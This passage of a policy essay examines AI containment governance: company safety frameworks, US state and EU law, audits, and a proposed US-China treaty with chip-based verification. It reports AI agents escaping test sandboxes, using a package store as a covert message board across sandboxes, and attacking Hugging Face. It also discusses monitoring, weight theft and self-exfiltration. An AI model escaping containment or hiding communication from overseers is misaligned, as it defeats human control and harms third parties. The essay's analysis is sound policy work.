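Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards the new document as a plan that the company can change at any time, so readers have to trust the company. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

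GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments the company won't keep, and that the effect will depend on what Anthropic and its competitors do next. GovAI is right that a false promise is worse than none, since it may make outsiders less careful. But outsiders most need a company's promise when competition is fierce, and a promise that gives way to competition is least useful then.

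The policy has had nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes, so outsiders can see when it changes a commitment. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within the company's governance, but nobody outside Anthropic can block a change.

In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges a model with severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment to be "very unlikely". If such a model existed, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is therefore much more confident that it has no such model than that its barriers and monitoring would stop one.

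### OpenAI's proposal to argue for safety first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' policies thus make some of their caution depend on what competitors do.

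Other OpenAI rules focus on models the public can use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European requirements. It covers models deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get round oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that takes effect at release would not have applied to that model before the attack.

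In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers produce safety cases before frontier training begins. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them for advanced AI, and held that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

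A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests in June and July would probably have included the claim that agents in different sandboxes could not communicate, along with the evidence for it. On 27 June, responders found the agents using the package store as a message board, which they could treat as odd behaviour in a hacking test. If the claim had been written down, they would have known that part of the argument for running the test was false, and somebody would have had to repair the argument or stop the test.

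This works only if someone checks the document against events and has the authority to reject it. An operator that writes and approves its own safety case can make a persuasive case for an unsafe box. Feakins and colleagues call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" and argue for rethinking the foundations of such cases, so a law requiring them now would rely on methods that experts have not settled.

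### The accord, the pledges and the federal guidance

The White House accord calls for four layers of control, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a board committee receives the results. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord.

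Unlike most company policies, the accord addresses containment directly. It asks signatories to ensure that their models do not hack or gain unintended access to technical systems, as had happened that summer. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to work out standards together.

They have since agreed that each company will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from 4 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, and each board committee will "aim" to meet by then. So the auditors may spend their first weeks without an agreed minimum to audit against. That is a small problem if the standards turn out to be good, but if they are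 vague, the auditors will be able to report compliance without having learned much about how well any company contains its AI.

Earlier in September, Anthropic had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had promised the same. Embedded evaluators could see routine decisions as people make them, which visiting auditors rarely can. These pledges are voluntary too, and the companies decide what the evaluators may see and publish.

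The federal practices of 16 October are more concrete. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a "control incident" occurs when agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's controls, even if nobody is hurt. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the American government's new official name for AI.) Under the practices, operators should limit what agents can reach, test their own monitors, set rules for shutting down, and restart only when senior leaders accept the risk. They should also share near misses with the government and tell the public as early as feasible.

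An operator that followed this guidance would have avoided several of the failures at OpenAI and Irregular. The Vanguard USA calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, though it is voluntary.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most strictly to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from models used inside the company, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

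According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's law relies on companies to design their own practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge, but it gives public bodies some power to check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later rules, since legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* says California still has to strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

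The second gap is in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model to evade its developer's controls counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the law did not require it to report the attack.

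New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. California also passed two laws on auditors in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 began as a proposal for approved private bodies to assess developers' safety. Both respond to the problem that an audit is worth little if the company can pick any auditor.

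Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, about every ten and a half minutes. If it expected regulators to catch one violation in ten, the expected fine for each would be at most $100,000, and any shortcut that saved more than that would be profitable. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably cost it far more, but only if outsiders learned of the violation.

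### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for the same company could mean $1.5 billion. With the same one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is $150 million, which would cover the salaries of many engineers.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can require access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

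The code of practice, which supplies the detail, requires signatories to guard against theft of model weights, including by a model that tries to copy itself out, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. They must report a serious cyber breach involving a model within five days. By that standard, Anthropic was fairly prompt in publishing six days after it found its first incidents, while Google was slow because it stayed silent until September. This comparison doesn't establish whether the Act covered those tests.

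The Act's main weakness for containment is its limited coverage. It regulates models placed on the European market and exempts research and testing before that point, although signatories to the code are expected to consider risks over a model's whole life. A company that built a model purely for its own research and ran it in America might have no obligations to the Commission. The more dangerous a company considers a model, the more likely it is to keep it in-house, where the Act applies least.

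### Will companies keep the box shut when it costs them?

The argument that they won't has two parts. First, a capable system is useful to paying customers and to the company's own researchers, so confining it means giving up revenue and research help. Second, rivals will not wait, so the careful company gives these up without making the world much safer. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge relies on the second part.

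A small example with invented scores shows what the argument needs to assume. Two companies each choose to wait or to race. If both wait, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1. A company that waits while its rival races scores 0. Everything then depends on the score for racing while the rival waits:

- If it is 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. Promises will not hold, but a fine worth more than one point would make waiting the better choice in every case.
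- If it is 2, perhaps because racing makes a disastrous accident more likely, a company that trusts its rival to wait prefers to wait too. No fine is necessary, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

Anthropic's promise to match competitors who contain their risks makes sense in the second situation, but many people who call for binding rules think the industry is in the first.

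In 2026, AI companies showed that they will sometimes pause training or hold back a model. OpenAI paused training more than once after its agents escaped, and it shelved a planned release. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April because of what it could do to computer networks.

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test, because no accident forced it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed training its next one from November to January. It planned to use the six weeks or more to improve security and alignment. It also barred newly trained models from research on their successors for 14 days. Amodei said that no security incident had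 prompted the delay and that holding models back had been costly.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, less than two weeks after the company went public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it counts against the view that markets always punish caution.

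The rest of the argument is better supported. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival kept going. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research also continued during the delay.

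All of these companies set the length of their own pauses, and most paused for weeks. This shows they will accept a short delay that they control, but nobody has yet seen a leading company keep a profitable system boxed for a year while a competitor sold something similar.

### Would inspectors see the right things?

Government testers have mostly examined models rather than how developers contain them. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had about 100 staff and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. These tests are valuable for checking whether a model refuses bad requests, but they don't show whether the developer's sandboxes are sealed, who reads the alerts at night, or who can stop a run.

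Answering those questions requires access to the operator, and the timing of that access matters. OpenAI's agents had internet access for about eleven days in July without the company knowing. A five-day audit held once a year on a random date would have about a 16 in 365 chance, or 4.4%, of overlapping with those eleven days. An auditor who reads past logs could have a much better chance of finding the incident, if the logs are complete and the auditor knows what to look for. An evaluator embedded in the company might notice it as it happens.

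Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers unusually good access to documents. They receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions and may publish their disagreements. But they assess Anthropic's written account of its safeguards, and the policy does not guarantee them access to the safeguards themselves. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess how well those procedures worked.

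To keep reviews independent, the policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic. A reviewer also should not be an organisation whose income and success depend entirely on Anthropic "and similar companies". A firm whose only clients were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would therefore not qualify, even if it could survive losing any one of them. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews exist.

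There are few experts, and they move between employers. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and experience at a laboratory may help an inspector know where to look. But inspectors also have a reason to go easy on a company if they hope to work there later.

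Public bodies can avoid some of these conflicts but face others. Britain has no frontier AI law, and its institute gets access through voluntary agreements, which it can lose because of a decision in another country. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. In September the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but would not promise that this was permanent.

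The American equivalent has had the opposite problem, because its government is close to the companies but has given it little money. It was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute has been promised £360 million, though that is a total rather than a figure for one year.

Methods are also immature. Government institutes use different tests, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of a common standard. On 12 October the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with them to develop these. Inspectors cannot yet check a company against practices that are still being developed, but they can check simpler things, such as whether a test environment that is supposed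 to be offline really is. That check would have prevented several break-ins in 2026.

Official investigators can compel a company to produce documents, which METR and the British institute cannot do. By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over Hugging Face. Such inquiries can establish who knew what, but they usually begin after the harm and may take years.

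### The case against heavier rules

Some opponents of regulation accept that the dangers are real but doubt that governments will handle them well. They worry about cost, misuse of power, and giving the least careful competitor an advantage.

The objection about direct cost is probably the easiest to answer. Audits and incident reports cost little compared with training a frontier model, and SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies from its main duties. Delay costs much more, so the objection is stronger against mandatory waiting periods than against reporting.

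According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI in his November essay but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam also expected established companies to write the rules for large laboratories and use them to keep others out.

There is some evidence for his second point. According to GovAI, the companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators had good reason to start from existing practices, but as a result Californian law enforces standards that each company writes for itself, which suits established companies with policy staff.

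His first point is the containment problem again, with the regulator as the keeper. It is strongest against an agency that can switch systems off at its discretion. The reported pressure over British access shows that governments do use their influence over models for national ends. The point is much weaker against a duty to report breaches, because too many incident reports can waste people's time, but an official cannot easily use them to silence a critic or favour a friend.

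Fist, Khan and colleagues share many of these doubts in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* but still favour preparation. They want measures that target serious and irreversible harm, have few downsides if the danger proves exaggerated, do not penalise cautious laboratories, and do not create a system that a few firms could capture. Their proposals include giving the government a clearer view of automated AI research and improving its ability to respond. If slowing down became necessary, they would have companies move resources away from the riskiest research once it crossed a defined threshold.

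Anthropic cites careless rivals as its reason for refusing to bind itself, but the same concern is also a reason to bind every company. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor, while Anthropic imposed only 14 days on itself. A company can accept the longer wait if it knows its competitors must wait too.

Congress can impose a wait only on companies within its reach. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits in a year would add up to about six months. The lead would shrink by less than that, because other research could continue during the waits, but nobody knows how much of the lead would remain. It would matter much less if Chinese developers accepted the same wait and Americans could check that they kept to it.

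## Containment across borders: a proposed agreement and how it would be verified

Even a perfectly kept box holds only one system. Other developers can build similar ones, thieves can copy a model's weights, and some companies release open models, whose weights anyone can download. National laws and company pledges do little to stop any of this when the people responsible work abroad.

### How much time one developer's restraint buys

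In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If a company built a dangerous model and kept it boxed permanently, the public could therefore still expect to download something similar about four months later. Rival companies might sell an equivalent sooner.

Open models may lag further behind closed ones in dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the lag at four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like a closed model from February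 on short hacking tasks, but only like one from the previous November on long tasks. Real attacks are often long, so seven months may be the better guide.

Public tests may also understate how far open models lag behind. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's general estimate of four months, the gap is nearly eight months. An average lag is also a poor guide to how long open developers will take to match a sudden advance. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April because of its hacking ability, and a lag of six to seven months would have put an open equivalent in October or November. But the AI Security Institute counted Mythos among the largest jumps it had seen, so open developers may need longer to match it.

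However, the lag measures only capability, and criminals also care whether a model will carry out their requests. The maker of a closed model can filter requests and ban users. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the downloaded copy. An older open model may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the newest closed one. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Yet according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.2's successor could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per release.

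Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Theft could remove the delay, because a thief who has the weights doesn't need to build anything. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte. A thief could copy it out of a data centre in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at one megabit a second, copying it would take about 93 days. The cap applies Lampson's idea of limiting the rate of a leak, and it works well against a network intruder but not against an employee with a hard drive. *Superintelligence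 Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists insiders and the conflict between security and productivity among the problems that technical repairs alone will not solve.

### A treaty to stop before anyone needs the box

Countries that act alone have the same problem as companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers therefore drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join.

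The draft bans developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that directly, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The practical rules therefore limit the amount of computing used for training.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
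|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a finished model | Banned | 73 days or more |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions | 2 years or more |

The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the agreement would require any larger group to be in a monitored facility. The times in the table are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at half their top speed with low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

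The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times as many operations as the ceiling allows, though it labels the estimate speculative. People could keep using GPT-5 and other existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

The chip limit supports this ceiling well, because few people would wait two years to break the ceiling. It supports the rule on further training much less. Somebody with sixteen unmonitored chips could download an open model and pass the limit of 10²³ operations in 73 days, without owning anything the treaty required them to declare.

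### Counting chips and watching researchers

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and register them with an international technical body. The country would update the register every 90 days and get the body's approval before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Tracking them is practical because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for printing them.

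Inside the facilities, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun some of the declared work to check that the chips had been doing it. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

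These controls would weaken as developers learned to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train on sixteen chips today would take 81 days after two years of progress and nine days after four. Within another three months, training it would take so little computing that anyone could do it without approval.

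The draft therefore also restricts research on making general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train, and on better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for medical diagnosis or drug discovery. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and station auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to watch. But they recognise that a new approach to AI might need only a handful of people with ordinary computers, who would be much harder to find.

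### Who would keep the treaty

The treaty would stop development, whereas a box holds a system that already exists. However, both limit the machines available, allow exceptions under supervision, and depend on people to notice a breach and respond. The draft answers most of the governance questions that a company's box raises. The technical body could pause a training run that worried it, and its director could immediately tighten a limit for up to 30 days. Longer changes would need the approval of a governing council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China.

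The council is the draft's weakest point. It must unanimously approve any surprise inspection, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still gather intelligence on each other, but suspicion is much less useful than an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, also allows surprise inspections, but no country has used them in the decades since it took effect, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

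A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the council could block a finding against itself. A nuclear-armed country also seems unlikely to keep its promise while a rival is bombing its data centres.

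Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse their new powers. They describe their numbers as guesses and say that the political will does not yet exist. They think the treaty would have worked technically if countries had adopted it when the paper was written, but that progress in AI could change that.

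The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. That may already have changed. By November 2026, Anthropic had reportedly told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. If finished models can speed up research that much, inspectors also need to know what those models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check than whether somebody is training a new one.

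### What an inspector can count

Nuclear inspectors mostly count physical things. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's declarations are correct and complete. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors over 700 facilities and uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors can detect that uranium has been taken from a sealed store because the remaining stock no longer matches the accounts, but they couldn't detect a copied model this way, because the original weights would still be there. An algorithm is even harder to count, because it may exist only in the memory of the people who understand it. The draft relies so heavily on chips because they are the closest equivalent to uranium. They are expensive, carry serial numbers and come from a few factories.

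Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that even chips are a poor substitute. He points out that enrichment plants and nuclear tests can be detected from a distance, whereas a data centre training an AI looks much like one forecasting the weather. Much of the necessary knowledge is public, and anybody can rent the computers. He ranks AI as the hardest to detect, harder even than biological weapons, whose makers may need to order suspicious DNA or test the result on animals.

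Koonin and MIRI are both partly right, depending on the size of the project. At the speeds assumed in the table, repeating GPT-5's estimated training in 90 days would take about 8,600 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect data centres of roughly that size to be relatively easy to find. But passing the treaty's ceiling in the same time would take only about 130 chips, costing about $4 million. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a group of 1,000 chips, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. So a secret attempt to match today's leading models could probably be detected under the treaty, but a determined government might well exceed the ceiling slightly without anyone noticing.

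Koonin also doubts that countries would want to comply. He compares an AI treaty to the climate agreements, which countries have signed but failed to meet because the costs were immediate and the benefits distant. AI offers military power as well as wealth, so countries would be more tempted to cheat. Voters would also have to go without better medicine and higher incomes, a much larger sacrifice than going without nuclear weapons.

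Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including its builders. The disagreement is largely about what winning the race would bring. A government has a strong reason to cheat if it expects to gain a military advantage, but very little if it expects to lose control of what it builds. Most governments now act as if they expect a military advantage.

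Koonin would limit international agreements to a few narrow dangers, such as AI that designs biological weapons or helps to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. Countries would accept these bans more easily because they would give up little. The bans might not be easier to verify, though, since the same computers can design a medicine or a poison. His model is the screening of DNA orders, which works because a customer has to get a physical product from a supplier, but a ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks would have no such checkpoint.

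### Threats instead of promises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an approach meant to require little trust between the great powers. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the leading states' situation.

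The threats are meant to restrain powerful states. Hendrycks and colleagues add three kinds of nonproliferation measure to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, developers would protect their weights from theft, and AI companies would build in safeguards against misuse. These measures would help with or without a treaty, and the great powers share an interest in them. They would do little about a capable model that its developer had chosen to publish.

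Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, but it still depends on verification. A state has to know what its rival is building to decide whether to sabotage it, and the rival has to know which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend openness about data centres and clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate. MIRI's draft also allows sabotage as a last resort, but it first sets a numerical limit, requires inspections and gives the accused country five days to answer. A government that relied on deterrence alone would have to decide whether to attack with less information, and a mistake could start a war.

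### Building the tools first

In recommendations from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour developing verification tools before committing to an agreement that needs them. Having the tools first would make an agreement easier to reach, because governments will hesitate to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive data centres if a device could make the same checks without exposing their secrets. The tools would also be useful for a narrower agreement than MIRI's.

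Such tools are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often take their place. Countries could therefore start with inspectors and replace some of them with devices later. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that developing chips that could report on their own use and resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years, although weaker versions might be ready in months.

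If training keeps needing fewer chips, there might be too many small groups of chips to monitor by the time good verification tools are ready. With a threefold reduction each year, two chips could do in two years what takes about sixteen now, and after five years a single chip could do far more than that. Research on the tools is worth funding regardless, but the risk of delay weakens the case for finishing it before negotiations begin.

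### Washington and Beijing

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once, and its *Summary* (2026) suggests stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps.

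The United States and China have begun with a channel for AI incidents. The United States announced it on 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, along with a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement set a limit on training or provided for inspectors. That same weekend Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

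An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's agents escaped from a test and attacked the other's hospitals. Its usefulness would depend on how quickly the operator discovered the escape and told its own government. In July, OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it found out from Hugging Face.
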